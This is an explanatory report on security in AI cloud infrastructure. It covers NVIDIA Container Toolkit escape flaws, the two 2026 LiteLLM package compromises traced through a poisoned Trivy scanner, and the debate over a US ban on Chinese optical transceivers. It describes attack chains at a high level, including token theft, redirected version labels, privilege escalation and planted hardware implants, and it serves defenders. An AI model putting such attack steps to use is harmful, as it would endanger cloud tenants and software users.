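Wiz reported the first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch 25 days later. The helper listed files in the container, checked that each was inside it, and then connected them one at a time. The container's contents could change after the helper checked a file and before it connected that file.

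The mistake resembles that of a hotel porter asked to move two numbered boxes out of a guest's room. He checks that both boxes are in the room, then moves box 1. The guest has rigged box 1 so that moving it pulls the "2" label off the other box and onto the door of the manager's office. The porter goes back for number 2 and opens the office, because he follows the label without checking again what it is attached to.

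The toolkit flaw let a container read the host's entire file system. The container could not write to those files, but it could still use one of them, the socket through which the host accepts commands to start containers. An attacker could send a command through it to start a new container with full rights over the host.

The patch did not fully fix the flaw. Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team with noticing this, and the security company Trend Micro also found the patch incomplete. The remaining flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359. Wiz withheld the technical details until NVIDIA had fixed it.

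Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second escape, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz demonstrated in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. The helper inherited settings from the container's image, and one of those settings could make it load code from the same image. The tenant's code then ran with the helper's privileges. In its advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA confirmed that an attacker could run code with elevated permissions. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0. Wiz published a working demonstration two days after NVIDIA's bulletin, a much shorter delay than in the first case.

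A third flaw in the toolkit, made public on 1 July 2026, is another case in which a check can be out of date by the time the helper acts on it. NVIDIA scored it 8.5, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), which also lists the attack as not easily automated.

| Flaw | Made public | What went wrong | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | The helper acted on files that had changed since it checked them | 1.16.2, incomplete |
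| CVE-2025-23359 | Early 2025 | The first fix left a way round it | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | The helper accepted settings from the tenant's image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | The helper's check could again be out of date | 1.19.1 |

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* confirms that version 1.19.1 contains the fix. In November 2026 the vulnerability tracker OffSeq listed no known attacks using the flaw. Its entry also advised users to wait for an official fix, although Red Hat was already shipping one, so an operator who relied only on that entry would have left the flaw unpatched.

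All four entries come from the same design, in which a program on the provider's side, with rights over the whole machine, acts on things the tenant controls. Each patch removed one way of exploiting this. MegaRAC's login check and Supermicro's list of regions had a related weakness, since both checks depended on information the attacker supplied.

### One component in many clouds

Wiz calls the toolkit a "systemic risk", meaning that a single bug in it endangers many providers at once. In 2024, Wiz estimated that the first flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments, but it published the figure without explaining how it counted. Briefly's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services*, a news digest, gives 37% for the 2025 flaw. Wiz sells software that scans cloud environments, so it has a wide view of them but also a reason to stress such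 risks.

The percentage also covers very different situations. A company that runs only its own containers may have the vulnerable toolkit, but an attacker would first have to get a malicious image onto its machines, perhaps by tricking a developer or poisoning a package.

 The danger is much greater at a provider that runs strangers' containers side by side, because the attacker only needs an account there.

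Wiz found that the first flaw was exploitable at several cloud companies. At some of them, an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster that many tenants shared. (Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines.) Wiz also described how an attacker could reach the provider itself by stealing passwords and keys from the host and using them against the systems that run the service.

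Many clouds therefore had the same bug, but an attack would not spread from one to another by itself. An attacker would need to run a container at each provider, and would gain little where each customer had its own machine. The first flaw did not affect some configurations because they connected GPUs by a newer method that did not use the faulty code.

Shared code also shortened the repair, because cloud providers can install the toolkit's updates without waiting for a server maker to adapt them. Wiz (2024) reported that Amazon had to update its own Kubernetes images for the first flaw. The repaired image's version number, v20240928, suggests that Amazon built it two days after NVIDIA's patch. Amazon was slower in 2026. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates its fix to 20 July, 19 days after disclosure, but that was still faster than the 37 days Lenovo's customers waited for a MegaRAC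 fix.

Wiz is right that the toolkit is a common point of failure, but the damage a bug in it can do depends on the barriers each provider has put between its tenants.

### Virtual machines as a second barrier

Wiz advises backing up containers with at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from other VMs on the same server. If each tenant's containers run inside that tenant's own VM, an attacker who escapes a container reaches only that VM's operating system, which holds no other tenant's data.

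This works only if the toolkit's privileged helper runs inside the VM too. gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, shows why. It puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel, and many providers regard it as a much stronger barrier than an ordinary container. Wiz found that the first flaw still affected it, because gVisor supported the toolkit and the toolkit worked on the host's files from outside the sandbox. Taking full control of the host was harder there, and the attack needed changes on some versions of Linux.

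VMs also help protect firmware. A tenant inside a VM does not have full control of the host, so it must break out of the hypervisor before it can use the internal channels to the BMC, then get past the protections around the BMC. A bare-metal tenant faces only those protections. Eclypsium warned in 2019 that a tenant who escaped the hypervisor could attack the firmware and, through it, other customers on the same hardware.

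VMs have limits, and hypervisors have bugs too. A VM doesn't protect a tenant who runs a poisoned image, because the tenant's own data and keys are in the same VM. A provider that leaves its management keys in the VM exposes them to anyone who escapes from a container. If several tenants' containers share one VM, the VM doesn't separate them. To switch to VMs, a provider that now shares one GPU among many customers' containers would have to divide the GPU among VMs or give each customer a whole one.

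*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that many GPU providers still lack a strong barrier, and lists container escapes among the problems. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. SemiAnalysis tested 32 GPU clusters at 25 providers over four months, according to Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't*. Hedgehog sells networking software for such clouds and presents the findings as support for its own approach.

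vCluster, whose software some of these providers use to divide Kubernetes clusters, acknowledges that SemiAnalysis twice criticised arrangements in which tenants share machines. The first time, in March 2025, concerned CoreWeave's older service, CoreWeave Classic, which gave each tenant a section of a shared cluster. SemiAnalysis argued that a flaw in the GPU driver or the container toolkit would let an attacker break out.

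CoreWeave has since moved to bare metal, which, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, requires it to separate tenants' networks with DPUs, as Amazon does with its Nitro hardware. With bare metal, there are no other tenants on the same host for a container escape to reach, but each tenant has full control of a host. The provider therefore has to close the channels to the BMC and clean the firmware before the next customer arrives.

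## The LiteLLM compromise: a poisoned package in the AI cloud stack

Separating tenants protects them from one another, but not from harmful software that they or their provider install believing it is genuine. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free Python package that gives programs a single interface to many companies' AI models. The malicious code searched for passwords and keys, which an intruder can use to log in to a cloud account or cluster without escaping a container or exploiting a firmware flaw.

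Developers usually install such packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Organisations also run it as a gateway, a server that handles all their requests to AI models, so the machine it runs on often holds the keys to several paid accounts. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), its users include NVIDIA and Netflix.

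### From a security scanner to a cluster

The attack started with Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner for known vulnerabilities. Many software teams run it in an automated build, in which a service tests, scans, packages and publishes their code. Publishing requires a credential, usually a long string called a token, and anyone who holds the token can release a new version.

1. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated builds on GitHub, the site that hosts its source code, and stole a privileged token.
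2. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but over several days. Trivy's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026) reproduces, says the attackers could have used a token that still worked to copy the new ones.
3. On 19 March they published a malicious Trivy, version 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a GitHub add-on that runs Trivy, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Builds that had used the add-on for years now ran the attackers' code first and the real scan afterwards, so the results looked normal.
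4. LiteLLM's build fetched whichever Trivy version was newest and ran it in the same environment as the publishing step. The PyPI token was stored there as an ordinary setting that any program in the environment could read.
5. On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They sent both directly to PyPI and left LiteLLM's public source code untouched.
6. Other people's builds and computers installed the new versions. The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers.
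7. Where it found a Kubernetes token, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and to install a backdoor on each machine, as FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes.

Step 4 is the least certain. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, call it their "present understanding". PyPI and Google's open-source security team also trace the stolen token to Trivy, but both may be relying on LiteLLM's account. Google's team places the scan on GitHub, while the founders say their builds ran on another service, CircleCI. The path is plausible and the timing fits. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) adds that Rami McCarthy, a researcher at Wiz, independently connected the CircleCI builds to Trivy.

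The code planted in Trivy contained a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua notes that the label could be a false flag but considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools.

### A frozen laptop

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, found the malicious release because of a bug in it. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, a plug-in in his code editor automatically fetched LiteLLM 1.82.8, which it depended on. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, and it started Python itself, so it kept launching copies until some 11,000 processes froze his laptop.

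FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the investigation that followed. McMahon worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its first diagnosis was a runaway loop in its own tools, and it told him the suspicious commands were not malware. He kept asking, and by 11:40 they had found the malicious file. He e-mailed PyPI at 11:58.

GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026) records that the Open Source Security Foundation's package scanner detected the file at 11:15, 43 minutes before McMahon's e-mail. PyPI evidently did not act on the detection.

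Accounts of how long the packages were available differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46, ending at 11:25. Both are too short, because McMahon downloaded the malicious file from PyPI again at 11:58 to check that it was still there. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first report arriving after 1 hour 19 minutes. Counted from 10:39, that puts the first report at 11:58, when McMahon wrote, and the quarantine at 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38.

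PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, but this differs from the number of victims because one build system may download a package many times, and some downloaders only store or inspect it. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. In 1.82.8, installing the package with pip, Python's standard installer, was enough to run it, because pip is itself a Python program.

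Few victims have publicly confirmed anything. FutureSearch reports minimal damage and no leak of its users' data. The largest figure comes from the security firm Hudson Rock, which in August analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the firm linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. This suggests that infected machines held data connected with those companies, but not that the attackers went on to enter the companies' systems.

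### What build provenance records

After March, LiteLLM (2026) planned to add build provenance, a signed statement of where a file came from and how it was made. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation. A record contains the finished file's hash, the build service's identity, the build instructions, and the source repository and exact commit (saved state of the code) used.

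SLSA grades how far a user can rely on the record. At build level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it instead of the developer. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key where the build's own steps can't reach it.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to store a private key. A build job proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, for a newly made key. The job signs the file and discards the key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. This leaves no stored key to steal, unlike in the PKfail case, where a private key sat in a public repository for months.

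A simplified record might read "file hash 20, built by service B from commit 5 of repository R", with B's signature underneath. A careful user downloads the file, confirms that its hash is 20, checks B's signature, and checks that R is the project's real repository. For the last check, the user must already know from another source which repository is the right one.

Such a check would have stopped step 5 in March. The attackers could upload to PyPI, but they had no signed record for their files because no build of LiteLLM's repository had produced them. The check would not have prevented the theft of the token, and it protects only users whose installer refuses packages without a valid record. PyPI presents these records only as a signal that should draw scrutiny to an unusual release.

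Trivy's users had a similar clue but did not use it. Builds ran the attackers' replacement commits even though these were unsigned and GitHub had signed the originals behind the add-on's version labels.

Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature, lets a build service prove its identity to PyPI and receive a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. FutureSearch slightly overstates the protection when it argues that this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. The compromised scanner was running inside LiteLLM's build, in an environment that all the steps shared. A more patient attacker could have altered the package there before it was signed, and the provenance record would still have been valid. LiteLLM therefore also had to separate scanning from publishing. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists that separation among the changes made that spring, along with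 Trusted Publishers and signed container images.

### October: malicious code with a genuine signature

On 21 October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again despite the new protections. The project's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

According to LiteLLM's first explanation, given on the day of the attack, the company had left an internal copy of LiteLLM reachable from the internet. That server logged output from Claude Code, which sometimes includes the user's GitHub token. The attackers apparently got into the server and took three engineers' tokens from its logs. They used one engineer's account to change the release process, another's to approve the release and the third's to delete the records. Two days later, LiteLLM said parts of this explanation were inaccurate or incomplete and published a fuller one, so the details may have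 changed.

According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company had by then tightened its process so that only an account tied to one particular office laptop could publish. But earlier that week, the team had temporarily widened the release rights so that two engineers could ship daily fixes. One of the stolen tokens belonged to an owner of the project's GitHub organisation, which let the attackers switch off the rules protecting the release code. The second person's approval added little protection if both people's tokens came from the same log.

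The altered process took its source code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. The real pipeline signed the release, so the signature was genuine and a user who checked nothing else would have accepted it. But Socket, a security firm, found that the build records for the container image named the lookalike as the source. Comparing that name with the expected one could have led a user to reject the image.

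This would not work against every attacker who controls a build. The changed build process could have started from the real repository and added the malicious files partway through. Its provenance would then have listed the correct source, builder and hash. A provenance record can be accurate even when the file is harmful, because it does not show whether the build instructions were malicious.

Provenance also does little against a dishonest maintainer. The best-known case is XZ Utils, a compression tool used by most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years, earned the right to publish releases, and in early 2024 hid a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. It would have let the holder of a particular key into affected servers. One necessary piece was in the release archives but not in the public source code, so requiring archives to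 come from a recorded build of the source would have exposed it. Jia Tan could have put that piece in the source too, at a greater risk of somebody noticing. Like McMahon, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was investigating a slow machine. He found the backdoor in March 2024 while trying to work out why logins were taking half a second longer than they should.

The compromised October release of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and its container images were available for up to 2 hours 34 minutes. Security firms spotted it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, so most of the exposure came from the delay in removing it. Automated tools did not all detect the malicious code. The public record includes a note that Amazon's scanning service found none in version 1.107.0, alongside a detailed description of the code.

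Wiz saw the attackers test stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after taking them. They checked whether each key could reach Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents access to AI models, presumably to use the models or resell access to them at the victim's expense. In a few environments they then listed the accounts and their permissions.

### Pinned versions, waiting periods and short-lived credentials

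Users can act without waiting for publishers to secure their builds. The table compares how the main measures would have affected the two attacks.

| Measure | March | October | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install only a fixed version with a recorded hash | Protects | Protects | Somebody has to make every update, including security fixes |
| Wait three days before installing a new version | Protects | Protects | Delays urgent fixes unless they are exempt |
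| Short-lived publishing credentials | Remove the token that was stolen | No help, as the real pipeline published | The project must use a supported build service |
| Refuse packages without provenance | Protects | Protects only if the user checks the source | Every publisher has to supply records |

**Pinning** means telling the installer to use one exact version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the latest release. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. A developer can pin a whole project with a lock file, which lists the version and hash of every package it uses. This protects the developer's own builds but not people who install the developer's package, because their installers choose versions again.

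The pin must also refer to something that can't change. A version label on a GitHub add-on can be moved to different code, which is how the Trivy attackers reached builds that seemed to be pinned. GitHub's site showed an "Immutable" badge beside the redirected labels. A commit identifier is safer because it is a hash of the commit, so changing the code would change the identifier. But pinning an add-on to a commit doesn't pin the other add-ons it fetches. Wiz (2026) warns that users who had pinned the Trivy add-on to a safe commit from before April 2025 could still have run malicious code, because that commit fetched a second add-on by its label.

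Container images have the same problem. In March, LiteLLM's official image was safe because its build pinned its packages. In October, the attackers' image carried labels such as "latest", and servers that fetched an image by one of those labels got it.

Pinning a package to one version becomes risky when people forget to update it. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. It later disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys, which affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 (LiteLLM, 2026). Anyone who stayed on 1.82.6 and never upgraded avoided the malware but is still running code with this flaw.

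Waiting periods work because thieves need victims quickly. PyPI suggests an installer setting that ignores releases less than three days old, which is about 28 times as long as it took to quarantine the March releases. If everybody waited, no user would discover a malicious release because their laptop froze, and users would depend on security firms to examine new releases. The events of October suggest that this dependence is reasonable for a package as popular as LiteLLM, but an obscure package may get no such attention.

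Security fixes are harder to delay, and Dependabot and Renovate, two common tools that propose updates, exempt them from the waiting period by default. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can now use a published fix to work out an attack before users have upgraded. It is setting up a private registry to distribute its most serious fixes before announcing them. This gives organisations with access more time to upgrade, but leaves other users running the vulnerable version for longer without knowing it. Attackers also have no published fix to study until the announcement.

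**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a stolen credential stays useful. Aqua was slow to replace its tokens, which gave the attackers nearly three weeks between the disclosure and the attack on 19 March. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system issues temporary publishing credentials, but only to certain build services. CircleCI was not on its list in April 2026, so LiteLLM moved its PyPI releases to GitHub. By October its publishing credential was temporary, but the engineers' GitHub tokens that could trigger a release still lasted long enough to be stolen. In November the company also replaced its stored image-signing key with temporary keys from Sigstore. This removed another secret that attackers could steal, but an attacker who controls the release process could still request a valid signature.

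## Chinese optical transceivers: whether to exclude hardware by country of origin

Hardware buyers rarely have the source code or build records that a careful LiteLLM user could check a release against, and opening a chip to inspect it usually destroys it. Some governments therefore judge a part by who made it or where it was made. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is drafting a rule of this kind for Chinese optical transceivers, the modules at the ends of optical fibres.

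### What is inside a transceiver

A transceiver plugs into a port on a switch or network card. A laser sends outgoing data down the fibre as light, and a detector turns incoming light into an electrical signal. Fast modules also contain a digital signal processor (DSP), which corrects distortion in the signal, and a small controller that runs the module's firmware.

A memory chip in the module stores its maker's name, part number, serial number and warning thresholds. When somebody plugs the module in, the switch reads this memory and decides within milliseconds whether to enable the port, according to *Transceiver Coding Compatibility* (2026), an article on a transceiver website. Independent sellers write this memory to suit each brand of switch, so the stored maker's name does not prove who built the module.

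The module has no management port or network address of its own. Operators monitor and update it through the switch or network card.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), one cluster built on NVIDIA's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, and a typical AI data centre has millions. Most come from China. The market research firm Cignal AI attributes about 60% of revenue from data-centre optical components to companies headquartered there. The largest, Zhongji Innolight, had 34% in the first quarter of 2026.

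### The planned ban

Reuters reported on 4 August 2026 that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Its four unnamed sources said officials hoped to publish the measure by the end of the year but could still change or drop it. According to Business Standard's version of the story, the FCC would bar all new models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Innolight's shares fell 13%, while those of three American transceiver makers rose by 7% to 18%.

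In February, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Department had shelved an earlier restriction on Chinese data-centre equipment after a trade truce with Beijing. In June the Pentagon added Innolight to its list of alleged Chinese military companies, a step that often precedes tougher measures.

Microsoft has since lobbied against the ban. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reports that the company met White House science and security officials. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, warned that AI chips already bought could sit idle for lack of transceivers.

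The administration has floated a compromise that would ban only modules running at 3.2 terabits per second, several times faster than those in common use. These should become widely available in 2028, and the ban could take full effect in 2029, according to BolNews' *Microsoft Opposes US Ban on Chinese AI Data Center Parts*. The FCC had still not formally announced any restriction at the start of December 2026, according to UDN's *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產*, a Chinese-language news report.

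### How the Covered List works

The FCC would probably act through its Covered List, a public list of communications equipment that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices that emit radio-frequency energy need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new equipment on the list cannot get it. The FCC can add equipment only after a determination by Congress or a security body in the executive branch.

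For years the FCC's Covered List named companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. In December 2025 the agency began adding whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that these category listings apply regardless of the seller's nationality, so they also cover a robot that an American company assembles abroad. In July 2026 the agency adopted a rule on components, which took effect on 13 October.

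| Test | Current examples | What it would mean for a transceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the product? | Telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE | Would bar Innolight's new modules wherever it builds them, if the list named Innolight |
| Where did the maker produce it? | Drones, consumer routers, grid-connected inverters, robots | Would bar new modules assembled abroad, including American designs, unless exempted |
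| Who made its logic-bearing parts? | A Huawei chip in another company's telecoms equipment | Bars the module if a listed company made such a part and could not sell the whole device |

"Logic-bearing" parts are those that process, store or direct information. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) gives BMCs as an example, and BTW Media counts optical transceivers among them. The FCC declined to extend the rule to every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction because it had too little evidence on record. The component rule therefore does not bar Innolight's modules solely because Innolight is Chinese.

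Nine days after the rule took effect, the FCC blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter that contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. According to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), there is no complete list of the companies whose parts trigger the ban. Huawei's 2023 filing of its subsidiaries, which it has never updated, left out HiSilicon. So a manufacturer has to investigate its suppliers' suppliers to find out whether it can sell its product.

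Products with an existing authorisation can stay on sale only if the maker does not change them. Without an exception, this rule would also block security fixes. The FCC has therefore issued waivers, which expire in 2029, so that drones and routers already authorised can keep receiving firmware updates. A ban on new transceivers would need the same exception, or operators would be running old Chinese modules that nobody could legally patch.

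The process appeals to officials because it is quick. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as very fast, flexible and hard to undo in court.

### The security case and the reply

Supporters of the ban worry that Chinese firms could steal data, install malware or disrupt service at American data centres. They also want to act earlier than the US government did with Huawei, whose equipment was by then so widespread in US telecoms networks that removing it was slow, expensive and incomplete. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that it is better to secure the supply chain while companies are still building the data centres.

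Chris McGuire argued in comments to the FCC that a chip runs its own firmware beneath the operating system, where a compromise is more powerful and harder to detect. One dishonest participant anywhere in the chip's design or manufacture could introduce such a compromise. The FCC agreed, adding that antivirus software and firewalls generally don't detect malicious logic in a chip and that owners often can't patch it.

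Cignal AI rejects the comparison with Huawei and concludes that there is "no bona fide security risk". It argues that a transceiver has no external management connection, has no storage and can't analyse data at the speeds involved. The transceiver is managed by the equipment it plugs into, which isn't Chinese. Many large operators also encrypt each link with MACsec, a standard for protecting Ethernet traffic between neighbouring devices.

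It also notes that US networks only ever contained about $150 million of Huawei equipment, far less than the value of transceivers at stake. That figure can also support exclusion, because Congress has provided nearly $5 billion for small carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, which suggests that removing suspect hardware later can cost many times its purchase price.

### What a malicious module could do

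Cignal AI is right about how operators manage transceivers, but an attacker inside a module would not need a management connection, because all the traffic on the link already passes through the module.

*FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype transceiver that looks to the switch like an ordinary 10-gigabit module but contains a programmable chip that can examine and rewrite the data passing through. The researchers wanted to add functions such as traffic filtering to old switches without replacing them, and were not studying attacks. They programmed the chip to replace the source address on each outgoing packet, with a table big enough for 32,768 connections. The program ran at the full speed of the link and used about 16% of the chip's main logic.

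The module drew about 1.5 watts, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary one. Its parts would cost $250 to $300, while a standard module of that speed sells for around $10. Tulumello and colleagues also designed a way to reprogram the module over the network, using specially marked packets that it would recognise and intercept. A dishonest manufacturer could build in the same feature without telling the buyer.

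The main technical limit is speed. The prototype processes 64 bits at a time, 156.25 million times a second, or 10 gigabits per second. An 800-gigabit module would have to process 80 times as much, for example 5,120 bits at a time at the same clock rate. Tulumello and colleagues say faster versions would need a more powerful chip, which takes up more space and gives off more heat. They also rule out complex tasks, such as analysing the contents of many connections at once, even at 10 gigabits. A hidden chip that recognises one unusual packet and reacts to it is therefore much more plausible than one that sends a copy of a model's weights to China.

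The three feared attacks therefore differ in difficulty:

- **Stealing data** is hard at high speed and harder still with MACsec, because the switch encrypts the data before it reaches the module. The module would see only scrambled data and the size and timing of the traffic. Links without encryption have no such protection.
- **Installing malware** would require a further weakness in the equipment at either end. The switch's software has to read the information stored in the module, and a programming error there, such as an unchecked length, might let a malicious module run code on the switch. MACsec doesn't protect this internal connection.
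- **Disrupting service** is the easiest. A few lines of firmware could turn off the laser after a certain number of hours. Encryption would not help, and thousands of modules of the same model could fail together.

These are inferences from how the parts work. Consultants interviewed in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) considered the concern valid but so far hypothetical.

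A planted part can also leak data without using the network. *Reflecthernet* (2026) describes a tiny transistor circuit hidden in an Ethernet cable during manufacture or distribution. When an attacker aims a radio signal at the cable, the circuit alters the reflection according to the data passing through. The attack recovered nearly all the data from 3 metres away in an office. The implant does nothing until it receives the radio signal, so monitoring the network would not reveal it. But the attacker has to be nearby, and the experiment used a 100-megabit copper link, 8,000 times slower than an 800-gigabit one. Reading data from optical fibre would need a different method.

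### What is known about planted hardware

The best evidence that governments tamper with equipment in transit concerns the United States. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden. It described how staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to surveillance targets, installed hidden access tools, then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box. This evidence is strong because it is the agency's own account, although outsiders have not examined any of the altered routers.

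*Interdiction in Practice* (2019) tested whether a small team could do something similar. The researchers took a commercial encrypted USB drive and rewrote the configuration of its programmable chip. The drive still appeared to work, but its encryption was weak enough for them to read the user's files. They had changed only the contents of a memory chip, so the drive looked the same.

Bloomberg's claim about Supermicro is much weaker. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed officials and insiders, that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on Supermicro server boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by its story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

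A few days later, Bloomberg published an account from a named source, Yossi Appleboum of the security company Sepio Systems. According to DV Hardware, he said his firm had found a tiny computer hidden in a server's Ethernet connector, which had metal sides instead of plastic ones to carry away the heat. Supermicro replied that it knew of no unauthorised components and that no customer had reported any. A named witness who describes a physical feature is better evidence than an anonymous one, but Appleboum did not make the part public, and his company sells tools for detecting rogue hardware.

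The attack itself is possible. In *Modchips of the State*, the security researcher Trammell Hudson explains that the BMC would be a good target because it has access to the host. He built a small demonstration device that altered the BMC's firmware on its way from the memory chip to the processor. But an attacker has easier options. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* points out that a supplier could ship outdated firmware with a known flaw and later call it an honest mistake. The Supermicro signature flaws would have let an attacker with administrator rights install altered firmware without touching the board.

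In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart Chinese-made power inverters and found communication devices that the product documents didn't mention. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid. Reuters cited two unnamed people, one of whom said experts had also found undocumented cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

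An undocumented radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall, but it could also be an ordinary part left over from another version of the product. The US Department of Energy said that such functions might not be malicious. The report did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined, and no public technical analysis followed. The report is reasonable evidence that some product documents were incomplete, but it only weakly supports the idea of a plan to sabotage the grid.

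The FCC added foreign-made inverters to the Covered List on 28 July 2026, but narrowed the entry three weeks later. It now covers only inverters that connect to the grid and can communicate remotely or accept a part that lets them do so. The revised rule therefore depends on both where a product is made and what it can do. Applying the same approach to transceivers would mean checking which modules accept remote firmware updates and how much programmable logic they contain.

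### What a ban would cost

A sudden ban would leave American data centres short of transceivers. Analysts quoted in Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026) estimate that non-Chinese makers could meet only 20 to 30% of demand. Cignal AI puts Innolight's revenue from data-centre components at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 32 times that of the American maker Applied Optoelectronics. Cignal AI also expects that Fabrinet, a large contract manufacturer, would need years to replace the three main Chinese suppliers. Two equipment vendors told Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* that a ban could derail the construction of American AI data centres. A ban would hurt both vendors, as well as Microsoft, but the vendors' warnings are consistent with these estimates.

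The capacity to assemble and test modules would be the hardest part to replace. Most high-end lasers already come from outside China, and Chinese modules rely on American and Japanese DSPs and lasers. However, Western laser makers need Chinese materials. They build many of their lasers on indium phosphide, a semiconductor that China placed under export controls in February 2025. Cignal AI warns that Beijing could retaliate by cutting off supplies for laser production and for small optical parts.

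This mutual dependence also makes it hard to define a Chinese transceiver. Counterpoint Research describes the industry as closely combining Western chip design with Chinese precision manufacturing. Innolight has been expanding in Thailand and sells outside China under the brand TeraHop. Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module would be Chinese if it contained an American DSP and American optics and came from a factory in Malaysia. A rule based on the country of assembly would let that module through if it covered only Chinese factories, but would also affect American firms if it covered every foreign factory. The research firm TrendForce, quoted by I-Connect007, said it was unclear which models would count as new and which manufacturers as Chinese, because the FCC had not released its proposal.

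CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, estimates that the FCC's 2026 additions to the Covered List will cost $5.3 billion over five years, or $7.7 billion if the agency adopts its further proposals. CCIA opposes these measures and wants rules that target identifiable threats instead.

### Excluding a supplier or inspecting the part

The best argument for exclusion is that inspection can't rule out changes made after delivery. A government can order a company under its control to change a product, so a module that passes inspection today may receive new firmware next year. Buying from several countries reduces this risk, since no single government could disable every link at once.

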